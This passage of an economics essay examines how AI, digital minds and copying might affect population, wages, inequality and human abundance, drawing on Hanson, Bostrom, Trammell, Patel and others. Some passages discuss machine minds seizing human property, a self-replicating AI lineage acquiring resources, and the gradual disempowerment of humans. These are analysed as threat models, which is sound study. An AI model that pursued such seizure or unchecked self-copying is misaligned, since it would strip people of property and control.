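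Their other evidence is that families have been getting smaller even in groups with many children. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries for which they have long records, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, schooling and residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but the average fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Many people also leave religion, and the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. These averages are weaker evidence about small, closed communities, which matter most for Hanson's argument.

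Research by the economist Tom Vogl offers some support to both sides. Arenberg and colleagues cite him for the finding that parents and children resemble each other only weakly in family size, and that this resemblance has had little effect on overall fertility in the past. He also finds that the resemblance strengthens as fertility approaches replacement, which counteracts further decline. Much of the world has only recently reached that point, so the effect may be stronger in future than it has been in the past.

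Hanson has become more doubtful about the timing. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection should reverse falling fertility now when it did not do so over the last few centuries, or rescue the declining Greek and Roman empires. The ancient comparison is not very strong. Collins and Page report that fertility was barely heritable before modern contraception and careers gave people a reason to differ, so selection had little heritable variation to act on in Rome. Replying to Hanson's post, one of the two argued that anyone who explains a long decline by culture still has to show how culture can keep overcoming selection, whose effect accumulates with every generation. One answer is that new reasons to have few children keep appearing, but nobody knows whether they always will.

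Abundance would change the reasons people have few children, and nobody knows whether birth rates would rise or fall as a result. Parents who no longer needed jobs, and had machines to cook and clean, might want a third child. Or better entertainment might make raising children seem a worse use of time. All the evidence on low fertility comes from societies in which parents give up years of income and career progress to raise a child, so it is a weak guide to a society in which they would not have to.

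### If people lived much longer

AI might also lengthen lives. Suppose three generations of equal size are alive, nobody dies from now on, and couples have 1.6 children on average, as Americans do. Each new generation is 0.8 times the size of the last, so all future generations together add four times as many people as one of today's generations, and the population levels off at a little over twice its present size. If couples have exactly two children, the population grows by one generation every 30 years indefinitely, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

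Longer lives alone raise the population only once, but exponential growth can return if people also stay fertile. A couple who live for centuries and have one child every fifty years would have children very rarely by today's standards. Yet with no deaths, a society of such couples would grow by about 0.8 percent a year and double in less than a century. This growth would not require a group with unusually high fertility or an inherited desire for children.

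Even then, people multiply slowly compared with machines. If every woman had seven children, the population would grow about 4 percent a year, which is roughly the biological limit. The self-reproducing industry that Binder describes would double many times before such a population doubled once. Population could grow faster than output only after industrial growth had slowed to a few percent a year or less.

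## What happens if the population includes minds that can be copied?

Digital minds, which might be AI systems or emulated human brains, can be copied, so the slow pace of human reproduction would not limit their number. A human lawyer needs about 25 years of growing up and schooling before starting work, but a copy of a digital lawyer could start as soon as it had a computer to run on. The number of digital minds could therefore grow as fast as factories could make computers, which might mean doubling every year or so in the self-reproducing economy that Binder describes.

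Low fertility would not protect high incomes, because nobody has to give up years of income to raise a copy. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2009), Robin Hanson put the median world income at roughly five times subsistence and predicted that it would eventually fall, partly because "we may learn to make people much faster".

### Copying until the wage equals the running cost

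Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that engineers learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells, before they learn to write human-level AI. They could then scan someone's brain, record every unit and connection, and run the model on a computer, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works. The result, which he called an upload, would act like the original person. Human-level AI now looks more likely to come first, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the economic argument applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply.

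Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires wages high enough for a minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy has to start out in debt for its own computer and body. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until lawyers' wages fall to her minimum. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might end up as copies of one woman.

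Her minimum might be comfortable, but Hanson thinks wages would fall below it. Uploads willing to work for less would make more copies, and lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. Soon most uploads would descend from the few people who value life even when it is hard. Hanson doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because selection would favor the lineages that earn the best return over the long run. Those lineages would keep only the leisure that made them more productive.

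Suppose a country has a million people, who each earn $50,000 a year in wages and another $50,000 from equal shares of its land and capital. Under the Malthusian wage equation, quadrupling the number of workers halves the wage, as in the example of the better plow. If running a digital worker who can do any job costs $5,000 a year, copying is profitable until the wage falls to $5,000, which takes a hundred times as many workers and raises output tenfold. The last column shows what happens if better computers then cut the running cost to $500.

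| | Before copying | Running cost $5,000 | Running cost $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and digital | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Wage | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Total output | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Income from land and capital, per human | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Average income of all workers | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The example assumes that the cost of running each copy stays the same however many there are. In practice, a hundred million digital workers would bid up the price of energy and building sites, so copying would stop sooner. Even so, the example shows that copying doesn't use up the surplus the way population growth does in a country where everyone lives by working. About half of output is still surplus, but it all goes to the owners of land and capital.

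Copying would stop earlier if one owner controlled all the copies. Hanson expected some families of uploads to limit their own numbers, much as software companies charge more than the cost of another copy to recover their development costs. In the country above, a single owner of all the digital workers would profit most by charging $10,000 for each and running about 25 million. If several owners competed, each would gain by running a few more and charging slightly less, and the price would fall back toward $5,000. Ownership would not make the minds richer, because owners would keep whatever the minds earned above their running costs.

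### Soaring output and falling pay

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds copying to a standard growth model. At first, computers raise human wages, because they do some jobs and make the remaining human jobs more valuable. Later, computers become cheap enough to do those jobs too. Investors then divide their money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both earn the same return. After that, wages fall along with the price of computers. Hanson compares this to the history of horses, which pulled more and better carriages until cars replaced them.

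Once machines can do all the work, the model's steady growth rate is

growth of output = (g + m × c) / (1 − k − m)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology, and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. The number m measures how strongly output responds to more computers, and k measures how strongly it responds to more of other kinds of capital. Hanson sets g at 1 percent and k at 0.5, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. He sets m at 0.27, of which 0.25 was previously labor's contribution. Output then grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Without machine workers, the same economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years.

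The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, at about 80 percent a year. After ten years, output is about 90 times as large, but there are nearly 2,900 times as many machine workers, and the pay of each is 1/32 of what it was. If humans keep the same share of all capital and their number grows 1.5 percent a year, income per human rises almost eightyfold. The computer that runs each machine worker also costs 1/32 as much, so the worker's pay still buys as much computing power as before, which is mostly what it needs.

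In this model, copying drives wages down to the cost of running a machine worker, but nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of about 4.3 percent again, and machine workers would multiply only as fast as output. The model also leaves out wear and lets investors build anything instantly. If people keep wanting some services that only humans can provide, with a weight of 0.05 in the formula, human wages rise along with output and the economy still doubles every 27 months. Hanson noted that a projection from past changes in growth gave doubling times of one to two years starting around 2025. That hasn't happened, though he said the uncertainty was large.

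In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a society of emulated workers, or "ems", and assumed that its economy would double every month. He put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch's interview about the book, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. In a 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thought that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would slow such growth, and that even doubling today's growth rate would be amazing. Binder's estimated doubling time of about a year falls between Hanson's and Caplan's views and rests on much more detailed data than either.

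One reader of the review asked what the ems would be producing in such quantities. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. An em economy could therefore have an enormous GDP made up largely of the things needed to run more ems.

### Rich humans, poor machines

Caplan and Hanson agree about much of this outcome but disagree about how to describe it. Hanson wrote that a tiny fraction of future humans, those "who are not robots", might keep a high standard of living, while most of our descendants would live near subsistence. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan translated this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that people can grow richer as their numbers grow. Wages would fall to subsistence for both humans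 and machines, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

Both descriptions fit the middle column of the table. The average human receives about $505,000 a year, five times as much as before. The average over humans and digital workers together is $10,000, a tenth of what it was, and the median is $5,000, because 99 of every 100 workers have only their wage. Hanson has said that his claims are mostly about the median. An average can stay far above subsistence if a few owners are rich enough, so it is a poor guide to how most minds live. The median fell by $95,000 because 99 million poorer minds came into existence, not because anyone lost that much. Creating those minds made the original million richer.

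The table assumes that those people own equal shares of land and capital, but most would lose out if they owned nothing. If a tenth of them owned everything, the other 900,000 would have to live on $5,000 each, as the digital workers do, but would also need food and housing. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* makes this objection by rewriting Caplan's slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, which it calls Karl Marx's vision of long-run development. Hanson thought everyone could benefit if people held a broad mix of assets before the change, or if governments taxed uploads and compensated the losers, but he warned that political systems often fail to reach such deals.

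Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is also pessimistic about people who live on wages. It discusses a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to the online reading group's *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom expects human wages in such a world to fall to about the price of a machine substitute, possibly below what a human needs to survive. This assumes that the substitutes are cheap and spread quickly, that regulation is light and that governments protect property. According to a companion page, *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks human life in the Malthusian period that followed need not resemble anything in history. Most people might be idle and live meagerly on savings, surrounded by medicine and entertainment they couldn't afford. They would be poorer than Caplan's comfortable shareholders because Bostrom allows the human population to grow as well,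 which shrinks each person's inheritance.

Caplan also doubts that the owners could keep their wealth if Hanson's assumptions were right. Ems would think fast enough to live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40 percent. By the same arithmetic, the chance within five years would be about 92 percent.

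Hanson answered, in 1994 and in the book, that most societies contain groups that could take over by force but almost never do. Short people don't kill tall people, partly because blond people might be the next target, and workers don't rob retirees, partly because the same laws protect both. He therefore advised integrating uploads into society rather than treating them as property. Caplan's own solution is almost the opposite, since he expects employers to copy only the most docile workers, who would never revolt. Caplan's 0.5 percent figure is invented, and the risk could fall if each generation grew up under the same stable institutions. Still, the calculation shows how much human owners would depend on those institutions lasting. Even a peaceful machine economy might outbid people for land and energy.

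### When digital minds have a claim on the surplus

People might share the gains through a basic income, but that could fail if digital minds also had a right to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a rapidly reproducing population could quickly exhaust the funds.

Suppose the country in the table, where a copy costs $5,000 to run, taxes a fifth of its output and pays everyone an equal share. If only humans qualify, each receives $200,000. If all hundred million workers qualify, each receives $2,000. The payment would then shrink further, because a copy with $2,000 from the state could live on a wage of $3,000. That makes more copies worth creating, and they push down both the wage and the payment until the two again add up to $5,000. By then there are nearly 200 million workers, who are no better off than before the tax.

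A government could instead give money to whoever would benefit most, but this would favor digital minds even more strongly. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a super-beneficiary, and suggest several ways digital minds could become one. Digital minds could need less energy than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They could also run thousands of times faster than a human brain, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Their designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

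These traits would affect abundance in very different ways. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that want only that someone has pressed a particular red button at least once. A trillion such minds would add almost nothing to total wants beyond the resources needed to run them. But a mind that never tired of anything could use any amount of output and still want more.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online critique, argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate individual claims with combined ones. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of the paths they list is that digital minds could become very numerous. The distinction matters because many people would accept that a billion minds have a larger combined claim than one person, but deny that any single mind should receive a human's food because it would enjoy the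 energy more. Large numbers of digital minds would still be enough on their own to cause the problem for the abundance condition.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans receive 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. If total output had grown ten-thousandfold, the human share would equal everything the world produces today, so humans might find it nearly as good as receiving all the output. Keeping to the agreement would be harder than reaching it once digital minds vastly outnumbered people and could outvote them if each had a vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, but they are uneasy about designing minds to consent.

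### One fast-copying lineage

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a single self-replicating AI would be enough to force others to compete for resources, whereas the argument so far has assumed that many minds want to copy themselves or that many owners want to copy them. His *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) responds to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which imagines a "solved" world where technology can provide almost anything at once. Schwitzgebel points out that evolution requires only that some things reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible. The first AI system that can replicate itself and bind its descendants to a stable design would start such a process. As long as its descendants reproduced faster than they died, their numbers would grow exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproduction would have to compete with them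 for resources.

A lineage that starts with one member and doubles every year has more than a trillion members after 40 years. It would also lose a much smaller share of its members to the majority's way of life than a human group with large families does, because an exact copy starts with all of its original's values. Even if 40 percent of all members gave up copying after each yearly doubling, the number still copying would grow by 20 percent a year.

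Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be hostile. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and superintelligent minds might collaborate on vast and beautiful projects. He thinks competition would also give people something difficult and important to do, which they might otherwise lack in a solved world. But the abundance would be unstable. In his example, a mind that wanted to turn a mountain into candy would find that ten thousand others had different plans for the mountain.

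The argument's weak point is how the lineage gets its resources. Software can't multiply without computers, and if other people own the computers, a lineage has to buy, rent or steal them. Someone who refused to sell a mountain would keep it, however many copies wanted it. So a single lineage can end abundance for everyone only if it earns enough to buy the resources or if property rights fail. It could then copy itself until wages fell to the cost of running a copy, as in Hanson's model. Either route is easier to imagine over centuries than over decades. Controls on copying could prevent both, but only if nobody found a way around them.

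### Do the copies count?

Much of this argument doesn't depend on whether digital minds are conscious. A machine that feels nothing can still do a lawyer's job, so copying could still push down wages and raise output. Unconscious machines could also still fill the world with copies of themselves. Whether people lost their abundance would depend on what they owned.

The number of claimants depends on whether the digital workers are conscious. Caplan points out that robots without mental states would not "consume" their wages, just as his toaster does not eat bread. If the digital workers have no mental states, the $5,000 spent on each of them in the middle column of the table is a cost of production, like electricity, and the country has a million claimants whose incomes have risen fivefold. If they do have interests of their own, the same country, with the same factories and output, has a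 hundred million claimants, and their average income is a tenth of its former level.

Systems with no interests might do most machine work, and engineers might prefer to build them that way. A reader of Caplan's review thought that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would also know how to remove its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. His point is stronger for copies of human brains than for AI systems, which engineers train from scratch. It is unsettled whether those systems could be conscious. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, from whether there is enough evidence to treat it as one. A government would have to decide who gets a basic income based on the evidence alone.

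Bostrom worries that competition might remove consciousness. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a distant future without a singleton, a single authority able to enforce rules on everyone. Minds that spent time on play or love might lose ground to minds that only worked, and conscious experience might disappear too if it were an inefficient way to process information. The result could be a rich and busy civilization with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth, a "Disneyland without children". In a reply, Bayesian Investor (2017) finds Bostrom's cautious version of the worry hard to disagree with but doesn't share the fear.

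Schwitzgebel's argument instead suggests that competition could preserve consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious because everything would come easily to it, so it would not need effortful thought. Schwitzgebel thinks this underplays competition, since equally able rivals would keep setting it hard problems. Choosing between these views would require knowing what consciousness is for, which nobody knows.

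If the copies are conscious, it matters how well they would live on an income that only covers the cost of running them. Hanson argues that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhausting physical labor, and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement at a slower speed. For a human, subsistence means barely enough food, but a virtual feast might cost an em very little. Caplan replies that employers could threaten ems with pain and carry out the threat. Torture is rare in modern workplaces because free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard because they feared execution. An em that someone owns, or that a thief has copied, couldn't quit. On this view, the quality of life at subsistence depends less on income than on whether the mind is free to leave or to stop. Shulman and Bostrom warn that owners might also routinely erase minds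 that could have gone on living, because a newer version would earn more on the same computer.

Cheap virtual luxury also has a limit. Caplan asked why everyone couldn't preside over a simulated utopia, since economic value doesn't have to be made of atoms. The economist Tyler Cowen commented that this helped Hanson's case, because virtual people would be the easiest thing to produce. Another reader explained that computing power used to make one mind's surroundings more beautiful could instead run another mind. If whoever controls the computers gains more from an extra worker than from better surroundings, they would cut the surroundings first.

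## Could people lose their abundance while the economy keeps growing?

People could also lose their abundance without new claimants appearing. Even if machines had no interests of their own and output rose every year, most people might be able to afford less than before. Their purchasing power depends on wages, property, state support and prices, and full automation would affect all of these.

### Wages when machines can do every job

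Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI that full automation could push wages below subsistence. The reasoning resembles Malthus's, except that machines rather than people would multiply while land and other inputs stayed fixed.

Suppose a robot can do work that takes a skilled person an hour using one kilowatt-hour of electricity, and robots cost almost nothing. No employer would pay a person more for that hour than the price of a kilowatt-hour. Eight hours of work would then buy at most eight kilowatt-hours, and the average American home uses nearly 30 a day.

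In a post about full automation and wages, Trammell argues that this reasoning overlooks how valuable electricity would become. If a kilowatt-hour can do an hour of skilled work, the owners of power plants can charge a lot for it. The worker's pay might then buy very little electricity but still buy as many manufactured goods as before.

Trammell shows that wages could rise, stay level or fall, depending on how machines and people work together. In the formulas below, M is the amount of machine capital, and there is one unit of labor. The wage is what one more unit of labor would add to output.

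Machines replace workers but also make them more productive: output = (√M + 1)²

Machines only replace workers: output = M + 1

Machines only replace workers, and land is limited: output = √(M + 1)

| Machine capital (M) | Machines also help workers | Machines only replace workers | Machines only replace workers, limited land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output 4, wage 2 | output 2, wage 1 | output 1.4, wage 0.35 |
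| 100 | output 121, wage 11 | output 101, wage 1 | output 10, wage 0.05 |
| 10,000 | output 10,201, wage 101 | output 10,001, wage 1 | output 100, wage 0.005 |

Labor's share of income falls toward zero in all three cases, but wages fall only when land is limited. Wages rise fiftyfold if machines help workers even a little. They stay level if machines only replace workers, because adding robots is then like adding people who bring their own tools, which makes the economy larger without making anyone's work less valuable. When land is limited, wages fall about seventyfold while output rises about seventyfold.

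Trammell thinks the limit on land is weak for now because the owners of natural resources receive only a small share of output. He adds that this holds only while the economy stays fairly close to its present state, which it would soon leave if it doubled every year.

Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. Investors can put capital into fully automated factories or into tools for workers, and they choose whichever earns more. In a simple version of Trammell's formula for this case, a tenfold improvement in automated factories leads investors to withdraw 99 percent of workers' tools, and wages fall by 90 percent. Wages would stay level only if the technology that helps workers improved as fast as the factories.

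In the discussion below the post, Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions he had set out, and that he found them fairly plausible. The two therefore agree about the theory but disagree about how likely the conditions are, and there is little evidence to settle that.

Many economists are reassured by comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for the tasks where they beat people by the most and leave the rest to people. But the principle guarantees only that some wage is worth paying, and that wage might not cover food. Patel doubts that people would get even that, because machines may think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Fitting a person into such a process could cost more than their work is worth.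 Customers who insist on human service would still need people, but only if those customers had incomes to spend.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Long before full automation, a falling labor share could give the false impression that pay was falling. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share drops from 60 percent to 45.2 percent by 2030, but the economy is 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) stresses that workers as a group would therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. When he extended the three scenarios to ten years, only the modest one left workers as a group needing compensation.

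The same arithmetic gives the output needed to keep total wages level:

output needed = 0.60 / labor share

Compared with an economy without AI, output would have to double to keep wages level if the labor share fell to 30 percent. It would have to rise tenfold if the share fell to 6 percent, and sixtyfold if it fell to 1 percent. Self-reproducing industry might raise output that much, but wages would still fall if land were scarce. In that case, shown in the last column of the wage table, the labor share falls faster than output rises.

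Total wages also hide large differences between occupations. In the extreme scenario, people in cognitive occupations lose income while others gain, and restoring the cognitive workers' total pay would take about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues say that compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent. Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic, because an accountant who retires doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing from the start. He also cites two large compensation programs: US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid former slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. But both sums are well below 9 percent, and neither payment was permanent.

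Tabarrok also suggests taxing consumption instead of wages. If workers receive 45 percent of income and do 45 percent of the spending, they pay 45 cents of each dollar that a consumption tax raises. Moving a dollar of tax from wages to consumption therefore saves them 55 cents, and a shift worth 5 percent of GDP saves them 2.75 percent of GDP. Workers gain more from each dollar shifted as the labor share falls.

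Slow displacement might be harder on workers than a sudden crisis, because governments act quickly when unemployment jumps, as they did in the pandemic, but may never treat a gradual decline in pay as an emergency. Molly Kinder calls one version of this the "messy middle", in which AI takes many people's jobs before it has created enough wealth to compensate them. Imas, in his interview with Patel, compared it to the automation of telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, after which most operators found other work at lower pay. Trammell thinks the messy middle would require a narrow range of conditions, since technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make output grow quickly. He is less confident about poor countries, where people start with much smaller savings.

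### Competing with machines for land and energy

Even people whose wages hold up could become poorer if the things they need most become expensive. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have warned that machine production would compete with people for land and energy, and Korinek's work on artificially intelligent agents raises the same problem.

A household that earns $40,000 a year might spend $10,000 on things that need a lot of land and energy, such as housing, food and heating, and $30,000 on everything else. If automation cuts the cost of everything else by 99 percent, that $30,000 falls to $300. If land and energy then become three times as expensive, the household's old way of life costs $30,300, so it is better off. It breaks even if they become about four times as expensive. If they become ten times as expensive, the same housing, food and heating cost $100,000. The household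 can then afford only 40 percent of them, even if it buys nothing else, although everything else is still 99 percent cheaper than before.

So far, there is little sign of such a squeeze across the whole economy. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of global income, and this share shows few signs of rising, according to Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Land far from cities is still cheap. The median American house costs $411,000, mostly for the building and for being near other people. The same money would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to rise toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time.

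In slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek describes a more hopeful outcome, in which machine-made goods keep getting cheaper and the scarce inputs are those of the human economy, such as "human touch". People would then own the scarce inputs, because they would be selling their own time, whereas most people own little or no land or electricity.

### Owning the machines

People who could no longer live on wages might live on income from property instead, but about a quarter of people in the United States have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated industry.

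The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In their essay, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. Extra machines were of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. They think this will stop once robots can do the work. Without heavy redistribution, they conclude, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, especially those who save the most.

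Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For income in the United States it is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think the coefficient could settle at around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital, even with everyone saving at the same rate. The gap between countries would probably widen too. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better machines, and that would no longer help if machines could run without workers.

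In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Investors keep adding machines only if the return covers the machines' yearly loss of value plus what investors want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Fast progress makes machines lose value sooner by making them obsolete. Suppose each machine earns at least 20 percent of its price a year, however many there are, and investors want 4 percent. If machines lose 10 percent of their value a year, investors need 14 percent and always get more, so capital grows without limit and the labor share shrinks toward zero. If machines lose 30 percent a year, investors need 34 percent. In an economy where machines also help workers, as in the first formula for wages, investors would then stop adding machines while labor still received about 41 percent of output.

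Albrecht's objection matters most during the transition, when production still depends on workers and returns on capital are modest. It is weaker after full automation, because in Binder's model the stock of machines can double in little more than a year, even after replacing those that wear out. At that rate of return, investors would have no reason to stop investing until land or energy ran short.

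### Owners who never have enough

Owners with unlimited wants might also gradually displace those who can be satisfied. Suppose two people each start with $1 million and earn 7 percent a year. One spends 4 percent of her wealth each year, so it grows at 3 percent. The other never feels she has enough and spends only 2 percent, so hers grows at 5 percent.

| Year | Wealth growing at 3% | Wealth growing at 5% | Share held by the slower saver |
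|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 36 | $2.9 million | $5.8 million | 33% |
| 100 | $19 million | $132 million | 13% |
| 240 | $1.2 billion | $122 billion | 1% |

The slower saver never becomes poor. After a century she spends about $770,000 a year, up from $40,000, and if she wants only goods that machines can make, she is better off than when she started. She loses only on things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rises in proportion to the two women's total wealth, her fortune buys a quarter as much land after 100 years as it did at the start, and a fiftieth as much after 240.

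Trammell and Patel discussed this in their interview with Imas. One such owner is the philanthropist who always has more people to help, and Trammell also imagined people who want to fill the universe with monuments to themselves. Even a few such people could eventually own most wealth. If they started with 1 percent of all wealth, and theirs grew 5 percent a year while everyone else's grew 3 percent, they would own half after about 240 years. At 50 and 30 percent, which an industrial explosion might allow, it would take about 32 years.

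Imas objected that the great industrialists of the past spent money on libraries and then died. He thinks most people who accumulate wealth want admiration and at some point spend their money. Trammell answered that some people have always had unlimited wants, but that heirs who squandered fortunes and foundations that spent them kept any one family from taking over. Long lives, trusts that forbid heirs to spend, and AI managers that follow instructions faithfully could remove these checks. Both are right about history, so the argument depends on whether wealth will keep dispersing as it has so far. In a fully automated economy, an heir who spent a fortune could not earn another by working.

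Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects the premises, especially that people would go on owning the capital. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. If they could not own property, he thinks it would be hard for them to do business. He also doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of advanced AI. Trammell and Patel assume that property rights survive but do not claim that they would, so their essay describes a fairly optimistic case.

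### When firms and states no longer need people

People's claims to property and income depend on a state that enforces them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over states and firms without a coup or an AI rebellion. States and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each time an institution replaces some of these people with AI, it has a little less reason to do what people want.

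A state that raises most of its revenue from ten million workers has good reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it can't ignore a general strike. If it collected the same revenue from ten automated companies, it would need only the companies' cooperation. Public schools and hospitals would then depend on goodwill or elections, and the elections would depend on powerful people continuing to respect the results.

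Trammell and Patel discuss a similar argument, that industrialization spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize, so democracy might fade once workers lost that power. They answer that real power can also come from the ability to destroy. For instance, AI may enable many people to make biological weapons, and a society could find some safer way to ensure that ordinary people keep enough power. They compare this to going to the gym, which people began to do when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

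Kulveit, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, finds this unconvincing. Elections are only one source of people's control over the state. People also do the state's thinking, staff its army and police, and can revolt. Kulveit expects all these sources of control to weaken at about the same time as the labor share falls. Biological weapons would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state that ran mostly on machines. If they did threaten the state, its rulers would have a reason to restrict people's freedom.

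Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large groups whose labor has little market value, above all the elderly. A rich person who refuses to pay taxes is punished by a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and each of those taxpayers would be punished too if they refused. This arrangement could continue indefinitely even if the people it supports posed no threat.

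That is a precedent, but an imperfect one. Pensioners vote, most of them once worked, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had to support a whole population whose work it did not need, at a time when machines could also replace the police. Of the dangers in this section, this loss of power seems the hardest to reverse, because people who have lost influence can't vote themselves a larger share.

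### How small a share would be enough?

Even a small share of output might be plenty, if people could secure it. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's with the same population, a 1 percent tax on output would raise enough to give everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a very small tax would be enough if a government stayed in control and could enforce it. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that AI could in principle become productive enough to support everyone even if it created no new jobs. These payments would buy mostly machine-made goods, so they would offer little protection against expensive land.

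Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and that source of revenue shrinks as labor's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish rents from the normal return that induces people to invest. Taxing land rent does no economic harm, because the land stays where it is, while taxing the normal return discourages people from building more machines. Trammell and Patel object that taxes on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income. That would be too little to stop inequality from growing. But 5 percent of an economy a hundred times as large as today's would be five times current world output, so it could still keep everyone out of poverty.

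To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital and an especially heavy one on large inheritances. They admit this would slow growth, which depends on reinvestment once machines do all the work. Albrecht opposes such taxes as long as labor still matters, because fewer machines would mean lower wages. Governments could reconcile these positions by waiting to tax capital heavily until workers no longer need machines to earn a living. By then, though, the owners of capital might be powerful enough to block such a tax.

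Owners could also move their capital abroad, and fast growth would make that easier. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 100 percent, this would take at most a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a lasting tax would need international agreement, and that a tax haven might soon grow too powerful for others to punish. Mowshowitz is more confident that governments could enforce such a tax, since they already know how to restrict the movement of capital and strong countries can impose rules on weak ones.

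Proposals for distributing the money differ mainly in how much control they give people over the machines, according to Trammell and Ho. The table combines their comparison with points that Imas made to Patel.

| Policy | What people receive | How they control the capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Only by voting | A later government can stop paying |
| Universal basic services | Free housing, food and care | Only by voting | Officials decide what people need |
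| Sovereign wealth fund | Benefits from shares the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder | People depend on whoever runs the state |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote as shareholders | The shares may be in the wrong companies |

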